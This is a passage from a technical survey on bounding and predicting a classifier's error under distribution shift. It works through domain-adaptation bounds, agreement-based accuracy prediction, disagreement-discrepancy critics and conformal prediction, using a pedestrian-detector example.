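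This estimate requires the best separating classifier, which is computationally intractable to find for most reasonable families of classifiers. Using a worse one underestimates the difference and makes the limit too low. The estimate must also include an allowance for chance that grows with the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. With 10,000 images from each city and 95 percent confidence, the published formula adds 57 percentage points for a VC dimension of 10, and large networks have far higher VC dimensions.

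Measuring λ requires labels from the new city. λ can be small when H is rich, because some network may do well in both cities, but a richer H also has a larger divergence. Even without a shift, earlier guarantees allowed an error rate about three times the lowest that any classifier in the family could achieve. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) reduces that factor to about two by removing a separate term for the best achievable source error, but its bound keeps λ.

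Stavropoulos also considers learning programs that may return no model when they cannot certify one under the shift. Even when such a program returns one, the error guarantee includes λ, so the operator does not get a number to compare with the acceptable error rate.

### Two worlds with the same images

The unknown term reflects a limit on what unlabelled data can reveal. Suppose 30 percent of the images from the new city show an upright, snow-covered shape that never appeared in the old city. The shapes could be pedestrians in winter clothing or posts, and the photographs would be identical in either case.

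The detector labels all the shapes "no pedestrian" and errs on 2 percent of the other images. Its error rate is 31.4 percent in the world with pedestrians and 1.4 percent in the world with posts. Any method that uses labelled images from the old city and unlabelled images from the new one receives the same data in both worlds, so it has to return the same bound. A bound of 5 percent would hold in the world with posts but would be far too low in the world with pedestrians. A bound that is valid in both has to be at least 31.4 percent.

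Retraining the detector doesn't solve the problem. Any answer it gives for a shape is wrong in one of the two worlds, so its errors on the shapes add up to 30 percentage points across both. Its error rate is therefore at least 15 percent in one world or both.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues prove this in general in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010). In one of their examples, the inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. The old data contain every second point, all labelled 0, and the new data contain the points in between, all labelled 1. The correct label for each point never changes, so covariate shift holds. The divergence is as small as the spacing, and each set has a simple classifier that fits it perfectly. But the classifier learned from the old data is wrong on almost all the new points.

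For any learning method and any amount of old labelled and new unlabelled data, some labelling of the new points gives an error rate of at least 50 percent in at least half of all runs. A second theorem gives the same result when λ is small but the divergence is not. Learning is possible if both λ and the divergence are small, and assuming covariate shift cannot replace either condition.

A limit on the density ratio rules out the two snowy worlds. If the limit B is 5, images that make up 30 percent of the new city's data must make up at least 6 percent of the old city's. At least about 600 of the 10,000 test images would have shown such shapes, and their labels would have revealed what the shapes were. The limit therefore makes up for the missing target labels by assuming that the old data already included every important situation.

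Ben-David, Luu and colleagues warn that correcting for a shift by giving more weight to old examples that resemble the new ones can increase error. They construct two problems with the same old data and the same new inputs. Reweighting before training reduces the error on the new data from 100 percent to almost zero in one problem, but raises it from zero to almost 100 percent in the other. Nobody can tell which problem they have without labels for the new data or further assumptions.

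### Estimating the shift with labelled target data

One response is to collect some labels. In *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, Chen and Xia (2025) identify a flaw in earlier measures of concept shift, which compare the old and new correct answers for the same input. If it never snowed in the old city, a snowy image has no old answer, so the comparison is undefined.

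They instead pair each new input with old inputs that are close to it, using a version of the Wasserstein distance, and compare the labels within these pairs. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, develop this into a bound of the form

target risk ≤ source risk + L₁ × covariate shift + L₂ × concept shift

The covariate shift is the distance between the paired inputs, and the concept shift is the average distance between their labels. L₁ and L₂ limit how fast the loss can change with the input and the label, respectively. This bound includes the term that was missing in the example of the network that always outputs "no pedestrian".

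Covariate shift is difficult to estimate when inputs have many dimensions. Two samples from the same distribution then look far apart because few points have close neighbours. This false distance shrinks roughly as N^(−1/d), where N is the sample size and d is the number of dimensions. With 20 dimensions, halving it takes about a million times as much data. Chen and Xia split each sample in half, measure the distance between the halves, and use that to correct the distance between the old and new samples. In simulations with up to about 70 dimensions, the corrected estimate stayed accurate. But an estimate can fall below the true distance, so the resulting error bound is not strictly guaranteed unless it includes a further allowance for this.

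Chen and Xia tested the method on a competition to predict the temperature at which enzymes lose their structure. They trained on 60 enzyme families and tested on 120 others. The estimated bounds were usually just above the measured errors, and concept shift accounted for most of the failure. The bounds also followed the test error closely on handwritten digits with changed colours. On PACS, a collection of images of objects in different visual styles, the bounds were much looser but rose and fell with the test error.

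In both image tests, the method measured distances between the outputs of the network's inner layers and needed a Lipschitz constant only for the last layer. Chen and Xia acknowledge that the constants of whole modern networks are difficult to analyse. Measuring distances this way makes the calculation possible, but the error bound is no longer expressed in terms of changes to the original images.

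An operator with labelled target data can use the simpler Hoeffding bound, which requires neither a Lipschitz constant nor a distance between the two cities' data distributions. With 300 independent labelled images from the new city, it puts the true error rate at most 7.1 percentage points above the observed one. The new method is more useful for diagnosis. A large covariate shift suggests collecting more varied inputs, whereas a large concept shift means that even familiar-looking inputs need new labels.

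### Charging for an unknown future

Another response is to add a penalty for an unknown future mix, as *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* does for calm and crisis periods. The penalty comes from an exact identity:

future risk − training risk = (future share of crisis − training share of crisis) × (risk in crisis − risk in calm)

This also describes the night-driving example, where the share of night images rises by 0.4 and the night error rate is 8.9 percentage points higher than the daytime rate. Their product is the 3.6 percentage point increase in error, from 2.0 to 5.6 percent. The bound replaces the difference in risk with a divergence between the regimes plus a joint-error term, so it does not depend on the particular model.

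The study tested the penalty on 25 years of prices for ten stock indices. It trained five kinds of model on eight years of data to predict whether an index would rise or fall the next day, then tested them on the following two years. The penalty had a correlation of 0.73 with the gap in risk when it was calculated with the actual future share of crisis days. When it was calculated only from the training years, the correlation fell to 0.08, which was not statistically significant.

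The higher figure is weaker evidence than it seems because the study calculated the gap in risk from the identity's own terms. The penalty and the gap both contain the change in the share of crisis days, so they would correlate to some degree however the models performed. The lower figure matters more to an operator, and it was low even though a classifier could separate calm days from crisis days almost perfectly.

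### Who sets the radius

Except for those based on fresh labels, all these bounds require someone to limit the future shift through B, a distance or a range of regimes. Gokavarapu and colleagues allow the radius to be either a design choice or an upper limit estimated from data, though the evidence behind these two options differs greatly.

Statistical theory can supply a radius for sampling error. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) shows that a large enough Wasserstein ball around a sample contains, with a chosen probability, the distribution that produced the sample. This radius accounts for having seen only 10,000 images of the old city, but not for moving to a new one. Even for sampling error, it can be too large to be useful, because it shrinks at the same slow rate of N^(−1/d). *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust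 Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that this rate cannot be improved in general, and uses known causal structure to get a smaller set.

Many practitioners choose the radius by testing candidates on past data. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) lists resampling and validation as less conservative alternatives to the theoretical radius. For electricity trading, *Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control for Virtual Power Plants* (2026) compares four radii and suggests testing candidates on historical prices to balance robustness and profit. But the certificate for the radius with the best average result may not usually hold. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* therefore selects the radius by how often the certified limit held on validation data. If no candidate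 reaches the target rate, it doubles the largest radius until one does.

This is a better test of a certificate, but it still assumes that future shifts will resemble those in the validation data. Validating a detector in ten cities without snow gives no evidence about how large a radius snow requires. A developer can also make almost any system pass by choosing a small radius, so a certificate should state the radius, who chose it and on what evidence.

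Sometimes the operator can control conditions instead of predicting them. If only the share of night images changes, version A of the detector keeps its error rate below 4 percent as long as that share is under about 32 percent. The operator can schedule journeys to stay under this limit and count the night images to check. Scheduling cannot limit changes that nobody has thought to track, such as a new kind of vehicle or a fault in the camera.

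## Predicting accuracy from unlabelled data

An operator can quickly collect thousands of images in a new city, but people have to label each one before anyone can count the detector's errors. Several methods therefore predict the error rate from the unlabelled images and the detector's outputs on them. Most give an estimate with no guarantee, but one gives an upper bound that depends on a single assumption about the correct labels.

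### Confidence as a guide to accuracy

A classifier usually converts its scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, like probabilities. The largest of these is its confidence. If a classifier is right on 90 percent of the images where its confidence is 0.9, and the two match at every other level, its average confidence equals its accuracy. Developers can rescale the scores so that this is roughly true on source data, but it often stops being true on new data.

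Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, compared several ways of using confidence. The simplest takes average confidence on the target inputs as the predicted accuracy. Another, difference of confidences, starts from the source accuracy and subtracts the drop in average confidence between source and target. Their own method fits a threshold:

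1. On labelled source data, find the confidence level for which the share of inputs below it equals the error rate.
2. On unlabelled target data, count the share of inputs below the same level. This share is the predicted error rate.

The pedestrian detector made 200 errors on 10,000 test images, so the threshold is set where 200 of those images fall below it. If 560 of 10,000 images from the new city fall below it, the predicted error rate is 5.6 percent.

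However, the threshold matches only the total number of errors, not their split between day and night. In the city where half of the images are from night driving, the true error rate is 5.6 percent. The prediction is correct if the 200 low-confidence test images are split like the errors, with 100 from the day and 100 from the night. If 180 are from the day and 20 from the night, 2 percent of each group is below the threshold, so the prediction stays at 2 percent.

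The table gives the average difference between predicted and true accuracy in percentage points, after rescaling. The last four rows use classes that group several kinds of object. In the "new kinds" rows, the test images show kinds that were missing from the training data.

| Source data and shift | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Fitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, newly collected photographs | 6.9 | 6.1 | 2.9 |
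| ImageNet, newly collected photographs | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, artificial corruptions | 8.5 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| Living-17, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new kinds | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, familiar kinds | 16.1 | 15.6 | 10.3 |
| Nonliving-26, new kinds | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

The fitted threshold was the most accurate of the three in every row, but its error more than doubled on Living-17 when new kinds appeared.

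Garg and colleagues also proved that no method works for every shift. Concept shift cannot be detected from unlabelled data, but methods can fail even if an operator knows that the shift is either covariate or label shift, but not which. Suppose 10 percent of the old city's images contain a pedestrian. A dim shape appears in 20 percent of the images with a pedestrian and 10 percent of those without. The detector answers "no pedestrian" for every dim shape and is right on all other images, so it errs on 2 percent of images. In the new city, 40 percent of images show a clear pedestrian, 15 percent a dim shape and 45 percent neither.

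The detector's error rate on the same unlabelled images depends on which kind of shift occurred. Under label shift, half of the new images contain a pedestrian and the detector misses a fifth of them, so its error rate is 10 percent. The error rate is only 2.7 percent under covariate shift, where a dim shape is still a pedestrian in 2 cases out of 11.

### Accuracy and agreement on the line

Other methods compare many models instead of looking at one model's confidence. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models of many types and tested them on source and target data. They plotted each model's target accuracy against its source accuracy. To spread out accuracies close to 0 or 100 percent, they replaced each accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies.

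The points often fell almost exactly on a straight line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on the newer CIFAR-10.2 dataset, the line explained 99.7 percent of the variation (R² = 0.997). For 162 models that classify satellite images, tested on images from later years, R² was 0.984. Target accuracy was usually lower than source accuracy, but by a predictable amount. Training a model for longer or on more data moved it along the same line.

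Fitting this line requires labelled target data, which the operator lacks. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way around this. Two models agree on an input if they give the same answer, right or wrong, so measuring agreement requires no labels. When accuracy followed a line, agreement between pairs of neural networks did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept. The method is as follows:

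1. Collect several networks trained on the source data and measure their source accuracy.
2. For each pair, measure how often the two agree on source inputs and on target inputs.
3. Apply Φ⁻¹ to these rates and fit a line through them.
4. If the points lie close to the line, use it to convert each network's source accuracy into a predicted target accuracy.

For CIFAR-10.1, another newer test set, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. For a network with 95 percent source accuracy, Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645, which the line maps to 1.205, a predicted accuracy of 88.6 percent. The line for true accuracy gives 87.9 percent.

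Baek and colleagues also developed a more elaborate version that uses each network's own agreement rates on the target data. The table compares its average error, in percentage points, with that of the fitted threshold.

| Target data | R² of agreement line | Error, agreement method | Error, fitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
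| ImageNet-V2 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 |
| Wildlife photographs from other cameras | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 |

The low R² in the last two rows is a useful warning, and an operator can compute it without labels. But a high R² does not guarantee a good prediction. On CIFAR-10.2, both lines fit almost perfectly, yet for a network with 95 percent source accuracy, the agreement line predicts 87.6 percent and the accuracy line gives 83.6 percent, so the agreement line is four percentage points too high.

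The networks also have to make sufficiently different mistakes. This is a problem for foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted with a little further training. Adapted copies of the same model remain very similar. According to *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024), the only reliable way to get the line from a single base model was to start each copy's last layer from different random weights. Combining several base models trained on different data could also work.

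### Where the lines break

Miller and colleagues already knew of exceptions. Models with 95 percent accuracy on the source data scored anywhere from about 50 percent, no better than guessing, to 95 percent on tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data. Source accuracy would have been almost no help to an operator choosing which of these models to install.

The relationship can reverse. *Deconstructing Distributions* (2022) assembled 1,000 correctly labelled images in the ten CIFAR-10 classes on which models with higher CIFAR-10 accuracy tended to do worse. One cause is a spurious correlation, a pattern that helps on source data but misleads elsewhere. For example, if most pedestrians in the training images are on pavements, a detector can improve its test score by relying on the pavement, and then miss people on the road. Wrong labels can have a similar effect. *Accuracy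 on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proved that, for linear classifiers, mislabelled training data combined with irrelevant input features can cause large errors on target data.

Spurious correlations also affect accuracy predictions based on agreement between models. In the experiments of *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), accuracy and agreement each followed a curve when such correlations were present, and the agreement curve lay above the accuracy curve. Models that rely on the same misleading pattern make the same mistakes, so they can agree while all being wrong.

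Popular benchmarks may understate how often accuracy on the line fails. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious correlations, and shows that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading datasets it examines still show accuracy on the line. The good record of line-based predictions therefore comes largely from shifts that were unlikely to make them fail.

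Averages can also hide a reversal within a single dataset. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 4,200 models per dataset. They then used an optimisation program to search the target data for a subset on which source and target accuracy had the lowest correlation, and checked the result on models not used in the search.

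For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation across models was 0.86 on all 71,433 images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 (77 percent). Models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs. The overall correlation was positive because accuracy on the remaining images rose steeply enough to outweigh the fall on the subset. The correlation on the most frequently misclassified images was close to zero, so the subset was not just a collection of difficult images.

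These subsets varied widely in size. For drawings of everyday objects, the largest clearly reversed subset contained only 6 percent of the images. Salaudeen and colleagues needed target labels to find the subsets, so an operator could not identify them in advance. If the next hospital mainly treats patients like those in the X-ray subset, choosing the model with the best source accuracy could be a mistake.

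### An upper limit from a second model

A best estimate of accuracy is of little use to an operator if it is usually too optimistic. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, instead derive an upper limit on a model's error on target data. They train a second model, the critic, to agree with the first on source data and disagree with it on target data. If the critic can do both, the source data don't rule out that the first model is often wrong on the target data.

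A model's error rate is the rate at which it disagrees with the true labelling, the function that gives the correct answer for every input. It follows that

target risk = source risk + (disagreement with true labelling on target − disagreement with true labelling on source)

The expression in brackets is the disagreement discrepancy between the model and the true labelling. Nobody can measure it without target labels, but anyone can measure the discrepancy between the model and the critic. The bound assumes that the true labelling's discrepancy is no larger than the critic's. With probability at least 1 − δ,

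target risk ≤ observed source error + (D_T − D_S) + √((n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2n_S n_T))

where D_T and D_S are the observed rates of disagreement between model and critic on target and source, and n_T and n_S are the numbers of target and source examples. The calculation has four steps:

1. Freeze the model and record its inner features, or only its final scores, for source and target inputs.
2. Train a linear critic on these numbers. One part of its loss penalises disagreement with the model on the source, and the other penalises agreement on the target.
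3. Repeat with different starting weights and settings, and keep the critic with the largest discrepancy on examples kept out of its training.
4. Insert the held-out rates into the formula.

Suppose the detector errs on 2 percent of old images, and the critic disagrees with it on 3 percent of old images and 15 percent of new ones. Before the sampling term, the limit on the detector's error on new images is 2 + 15 − 3 = 14 percent. With 10,000 old images, 1,000 new ones and δ = 0.05, the sampling term adds 4.6 percentage points, which raises the limit to 18.6 percent.

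The domain adaptation inequality also uses disagreement between classifiers, but its divergence term allows for any two classifiers in a family. Here one of the two is always the model in use, which makes the bound tighter. Restricting the critic to a linear function also tightens it. In the city with more night driving, an unrestricted critic could disagree with the detector on every night image, and so on 50 percent of new images and 10 percent of old ones. The bound would then be 42 percent, the same as the total variation bound.

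The restriction also explains how the assumption can fail. In the city where 30 percent of images show snow-covered shapes that may be pedestrians, a critic that contradicts the detector only on those shapes gives a limit of 2 + 30 = 32 percent, just above the 31.4 percent error rate in the worse of the two possible worlds. But if the detector computes the same features for these shapes as for an empty road, no critic based on those features can distinguish the two, and the limit may be far too low.

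Rosenfeld and Garg argue that the assumption is reasonable because the critic is built to contradict the model, whereas the true labels are not. They also cite evidence that simple functions of a network's features can often classify shifted data well. However, they point out that the assumption is equivalent to the bound, apart from the sampling terms. It cannot be proved in advance from unlabelled data, only confirmed for a particular shift once labels are available.

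### How often the limit held

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image datasets with δ = 0.01. The table covers models trained without the domain-adversarial methods discussed below. A prediction is "safe" if the true error rate was no higher than predicted.

| Method | Average distance from true error (percentage points) | Safe predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12.2% |
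| Difference of confidences | 10.5 | 16.7% |
| Fitted threshold | 6.7 | 30.0% |
| Critic using inner features | 28.1 | 100% |
| Critic using final scores | 15.0 | 98.9% |
| Critic using final scores, no sampling term | 8.3 | 75.6% |

The fitted threshold overestimated accuracy in 70 percent of cases, whereas an unbiased estimate would do so about half the time. The overestimate was largest where the true error rate was high. Rosenfeld and Garg also added a safety margin to the older methods, fitting it on all but one of the datasets. On the remaining dataset, the adjusted predictions were safe less often than intended and less accurate than the critic's.

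The critic's limit is safer but still loose. At the same 99 percent confidence, 300 labelled target images would give a limit only 8.8 percentage points above the observed error rate, with no assumption about the critic. The method is therefore most useful when even a few hundred labels are too expensive or would arrive too late. It also needs a reasonable number of unlabelled images, because the sampling term alone is more than 18 percentage points for a test set of 68 images, the size of some used here.

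Domain-adversarial training is the clearest case where the bound fails. This training adjusts a network's features so that source and target inputs look alike, usually in the hope of improving target accuracy. It also removes the differences that a critic needs to agree with the model on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs, so the discrepancy is small whether or not the model is accurate. For models trained this way, bounds based on final scores held in only 75 percent of cases. Bounds based on inner features held in all cases, but were 19.2 points from the true error on average.

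### A flaw in the critic's training

The limit is also too low if training fails to find a critic that disagrees enough. Disagreement is a count of differing answers, which does not change smoothly with the critic's weights, so training minimises a smooth loss instead of maximising disagreement directly. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (December 2025) proved that with more than two classes, the loss used by Rosenfeld and Garg can lead to the wrong critic, even with unlimited data and no restriction on the critic.

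An unrestricted critic maximises the discrepancy by disagreeing with the model on every input that is more common in the target than in the source. Rosenfeld and Garg's loss compares the score of the model's answer with the average score of all the other answers. With ten classes, the critic that minimises this loss still agrees with the model on inputs up to 1.8 times as common in the target as in the source, and these missed disagreements lower the calculated limit.

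Marchant and colleagues propose a loss of −ln(1 − p) on target inputs, where p is the probability that the critic gives to the model's answer. They present a proof that minimising the combined loss then maximises the discrepancy. With more than two classes, this holds only if the critic counts as disagreeing whenever p is below one half. For an input slightly more common in the target, the loss might set p to 0.47 without determining how the rest is split among the other classes. If two other classes share it equally, each gets 0.265, and a critic that picks the most probable class would agree with the model.

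The new loss produced the largest discrepancy in almost 80 percent of 130 combinations of model and shift. Its error limits were more reliable for most values of δ, but for small δ, limits from both losses failed at a rate above δ. The tests included models with domain-adversarial training, which may explain some of the failures. A better loss improves the search for a critic, but the true labelling may still have a larger discrepancy than any permitted critic.

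### Testable learning

Testable learning with distribution shift defines what a learning algorithm must guarantee if it may decline to return a model. The algorithm receives labelled source data and unlabelled target data. In the standard definition, it must satisfy two conditions with high probability:

- If it returns a model, the target risk is at most λ + opt + ε. Here λ is the joint error from the domain adaptation inequality, opt is the lowest source risk of any classifier in the family, and ε is a small allowance.
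- If source and target inputs have the same distribution, it must return a model.

The second condition prevents an algorithm from rejecting everything. But it still allows the algorithm to reject after any change in the inputs, even a harmless one, so an operator cannot tell from the definition how often the algorithm will be useful.

In November 2026, Stavropoulos proposed replacing the first condition with a limit on shift multiaccuracy error. For a model h, each classifier f in the family has a score, which is the rate at which h and f disagree on target inputs minus f's error rate on source data. The shift multiaccuracy error is the highest score. If f errs on 3 percent of source examples and disagrees with h on 4 percent of target inputs, its score is one percentage point.

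Computing this error requires no target labels, and it leads directly to a bound. Let f* be the classifier with the lowest sum of source and target risk. As in the proof of the domain adaptation inequality, the target risk of h is at most the target risk of f* plus their rate of disagreement on target inputs. That rate is at most the source risk of f* plus the shift multiaccuracy error, so

target risk of h ≤ λ + shift multiaccuracy error

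Like the critic's discrepancy, the new quantity is large if some alternative classifier fits the source data but disagrees with the model on the target. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the true labelling function has no larger a discrepancy than the alternative they found, while Stavropoulos leaves the unknown part in the bound as λ.

Computing time is another obstacle. For linear classifiers and normally distributed inputs with d dimensions, known algorithms for the standard definition take roughly d^(1/ε²) time. Halving ε roughly quadruples the exponent. Stavropoulos proved that the new condition is at least as hard to satisfy as ordinary learning from imperfect labels, so the known limits on how fast such learning can be also apply to it.

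### Assessor models

The methods described so far predict one error rate for a whole set of conditions, but an operator may also want to know which images the detector will get wrong. An assessor is a separate model that predicts whether a system will succeed on a given task instance. It learns from records of earlier tests, each describing the instance, the system and the outcome. José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues developed the idea as part of a research programme called Predictable AI. In *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argue that being able to anticipate a system's successes and failures should take priority over performance.

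An assessor can make its prediction without running the system, whereas a confidence score requires running it. An operator could use an assessor to plan a journey or to choose between two detectors for each stretch of road. Averaging the assessor's predictions over unlabelled images also estimates the overall error rate, much as reweighting the detector's day and night error rates does.

The estimate has the same limits as reweighting, because an assessor is itself a learned model, and its training records cover only the conditions in which the system was tested. Good systems also produce few records of failure. The pedestrian detector failed on only 200 of its 10,000 test images, so an assessor that always predicted success would be right 98 percent of the time. Developers therefore need to check whether the assessor's failure probabilities match the observed failure rates, and whether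 it assigns higher failure probabilities to the images that the detector gets wrong.

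## Prediction sets and abstention under shift

The system still has to respond when an assessor predicts that the detector will probably get an image wrong. It can return several answers, such as "pedestrian or cyclist", or it can decline to answer and leave the decision to a person or a backup system. Conformal prediction turns the outputs of any trained model into sets of answers and guarantees how often those sets contain the correct one. In selective prediction, the system answers only when its confidence is high enough, and the guarantee limits the error rate among the answers it gives.

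### Split conformal prediction

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes split conformal prediction, a simple version of the method. Suppose a classifier labels road users as pedestrians, cyclists or cars. Its developers want 95 percent coverage and have 999 labelled calibration cases not used for training.

1. For each calibration case, compute a score that is high when the correct answer looks unusual to the model. One common score is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the correct answer.
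2. Sort the 999 scores from lowest to highest.
3. Multiply the target coverage by the number of cases plus one, and round up if necessary. Here 0.95 × 1,000 = 950, so the threshold is the 950th smallest score.
4. For a new image, compute the score of every possible answer. The prediction set contains every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.92, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.08. For an image to which the model assigns 0.70 for "pedestrian", 0.25 for "cyclist" and 0.05 for "car", the set contains "pedestrian" and "cyclist". If the model assigns 0.97 to "pedestrian", the set contains only that answer.

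For a numerical prediction, the score can be the distance between the predicted and true values. The set is then an interval that extends by the threshold on either side of the prediction. A poor model has high calibration scores, so its sets are large, but they still reach the target coverage.

### Why the sets contain the correct answer

The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally probable. The order then carries no information about which case is the new one. Independent cases from the same distribution are exchangeable. The proof, which Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give in general form, works as follows:

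1. Add the score of the new case's correct answer to the 999 calibration scores. Nobody knows this score yet, but the proof only needs its rank.
2. By exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, assuming there are no ties.
3. The prediction set contains the correct answer if the new score is no higher than the 950th smallest calibration score. This happens exactly when the new score ranks 950th or lower among all 1,000, which has a probability of 950/1,000, or 95 percent.

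The proof makes no assumption about the model or the shape of the distribution, but it does need enough calibration cases. With only 18, step 3 of the method requires the 19th smallest score, which does not exist, so the set must include every answer.

The 95 percent is an average over possible calibration samples and new cases. For a given sample of 999 cases, the true coverage is usually within about 1.4 percentage points of the target. Coverage can vary much more between groups of cases. Suppose the calibration sample contains 900 daytime images, 9 of which score above the threshold, and 99 night images, 40 of which do. Coverage is then about 99 percent by day and 60 percent at night.

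Cases that come in groups can break exchangeability even without a shift. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, predicted how long jet engines would keep working from repeated sensor readings. When they set aside whole engines for calibration, split conformal intervals covered 96 percent of cases from new engines. When they used readings from the same engines for both training and calibration, coverage fell to 90 percent. The model predicted familiar engines more accurately than new ones, so the calibration scores were too low for new engines.

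### Loss of coverage under shift

If half of the images in a new city are from night driving, coverage in the example falls from 95 to about 79 percent. The total variation distance between the two cities is 0.40, so the probability that the set misses the correct answer can rise by at most 40 percentage points, and coverage cannot fall below 55 percent.

Lawal and colleagues measured such losses for 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, with a coverage target of 95 percent. When test cases came from the training conditions, the four conformal methods covered at least 94.6 percent of them on every dataset. The hardest tests used conditions that were rare or absent in the training data, such as hotter weather, higher ship speeds or a new engine fault. On these tests, the 11 methods that always return an interval averaged 40 to 75 percent coverage.

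In one test, models were trained to predict the heating needs of buildings with a glazing ratio of up to 25 percent, then tested on buildings with a ratio of 40 percent. Models built from decision trees kept predicting about 22.8 kilowatt-hours per square metre, the value they had learned for 25 percent, while the true average was 25.4, so conformal intervals around these predictions contained the true value for only 3 or 4 percent of the buildings.

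The size of the coverage loss under shift is hard to predict. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined eight supply-chain classification tasks before and during the COVID-19 pandemic and found losses ranging from under 1 percent to over 70 percent. Standard shift indicators flagged all eight tasks, but their values correlated with the loss at no more than 0.19.

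### Reweighting the calibration cases

Tibshirani and colleagues adapt the method to covariate shift by giving each calibration case a weight w(x), the density of x under the new conditions divided by its density under the old ones. The threshold is then a weighted quantile, so cases that have become more common count for more. The calculation also weights the new case and treats its score as infinite because the score is unknown.

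In the city with more night driving, the weights are again 5 for night images and 0.56 for daytime images. For a new night image, the total is

900 × 0.56 + 99 × 5 + 5 ≈ 1,000

At most 5 percent of this total, or 50, may lie above the threshold. The new image uses 5, leaving 45 for the calibration cases. The old threshold had 9 daytime and 40 night scores above it, with a combined weight of 205, so the new threshold must be much higher. For example, it could have 9 daytime and 8 night scores above it. Coverage is then at least 95 percent in the new city, but it may still differ between day and night.

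Tibshirani and colleagues ran 5,000 trials on measurements of aerofoil noise, with a coverage target of 90 percent. Ordinary intervals covered 90.2 percent of cases without a shift and 82.2 percent with one. Exact weights raised coverage under the shift to 90.8 percent, but the results varied more from trial to trial because a few heavily weighted cases largely determined the threshold. A common formula for the effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw². By this formula, the 999 calibration cases in the night-driving example are equivalent to only about 360 equally weighted ones.

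The guarantee holds only under covariate shift and with exact weights. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) notes that when the exact weights are unknown, developers must approximate them well, which is difficult for inputs with many dimensions. For an input with an infinite weight, such as a snowy image in the earlier example, the method must return every possible answer.

Lawal and colleagues counted such an unlimited interval as a refusal to answer. When the old and new conditions overlapped, refusals depended mainly on the effective sample size. The method refused 54 percent of cases on a dataset where this size was 12, but at most 1 percent on the four datasets where it was above 120. On the six datasets where the researchers knew the exact weights, the method refused 28 percent of cases with those weights and 26 percent with estimated ones, so better weights would not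 have reduced refusals.

Under the hardest shifts, the method refused 85 percent of cases on average. Refusing is reasonable if the calibration data contain no similar cases, but the remaining answers were not always reliable. For concrete older than any in the training data, the method gave an interval for only 3 percent of cases, and 67 percent of those intervals contained the true value. Reweighting also cannot correct concept shift, because the weights depend only on the inputs.

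### Moving the threshold after each miss

Adaptive conformal inference needs no description of the shift, but it does need to learn the correct answer after each prediction. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed miss rate α, which is 0.05 for a coverage of 95 percent, with a working level α_t that changes over time. The set for case t uses the threshold for a coverage of 1 − α_t. Once the correct answer is known, the update is

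α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

where err_t is 1 if the set missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working level by 0.00475 and makes the next set larger or leaves it unchanged. A hit raises the level by 0.00025, so it takes 19 hits to cancel one miss.

The guarantee holds for any sequence of cases, including one chosen by an adversary:

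1. If α_t falls below 0, the method returns every possible answer. It cannot miss, so the level rises again. If α_t exceeds 1, the method returns the empty set, which always misses, so the level falls. The level therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.
2. Adding up the updates over T cases shows that the level has changed by γ times the difference between αT and the number of misses.
3. Since the level stays within a fixed range, this difference cannot grow without limit. Dividing by γT gives

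|observed miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

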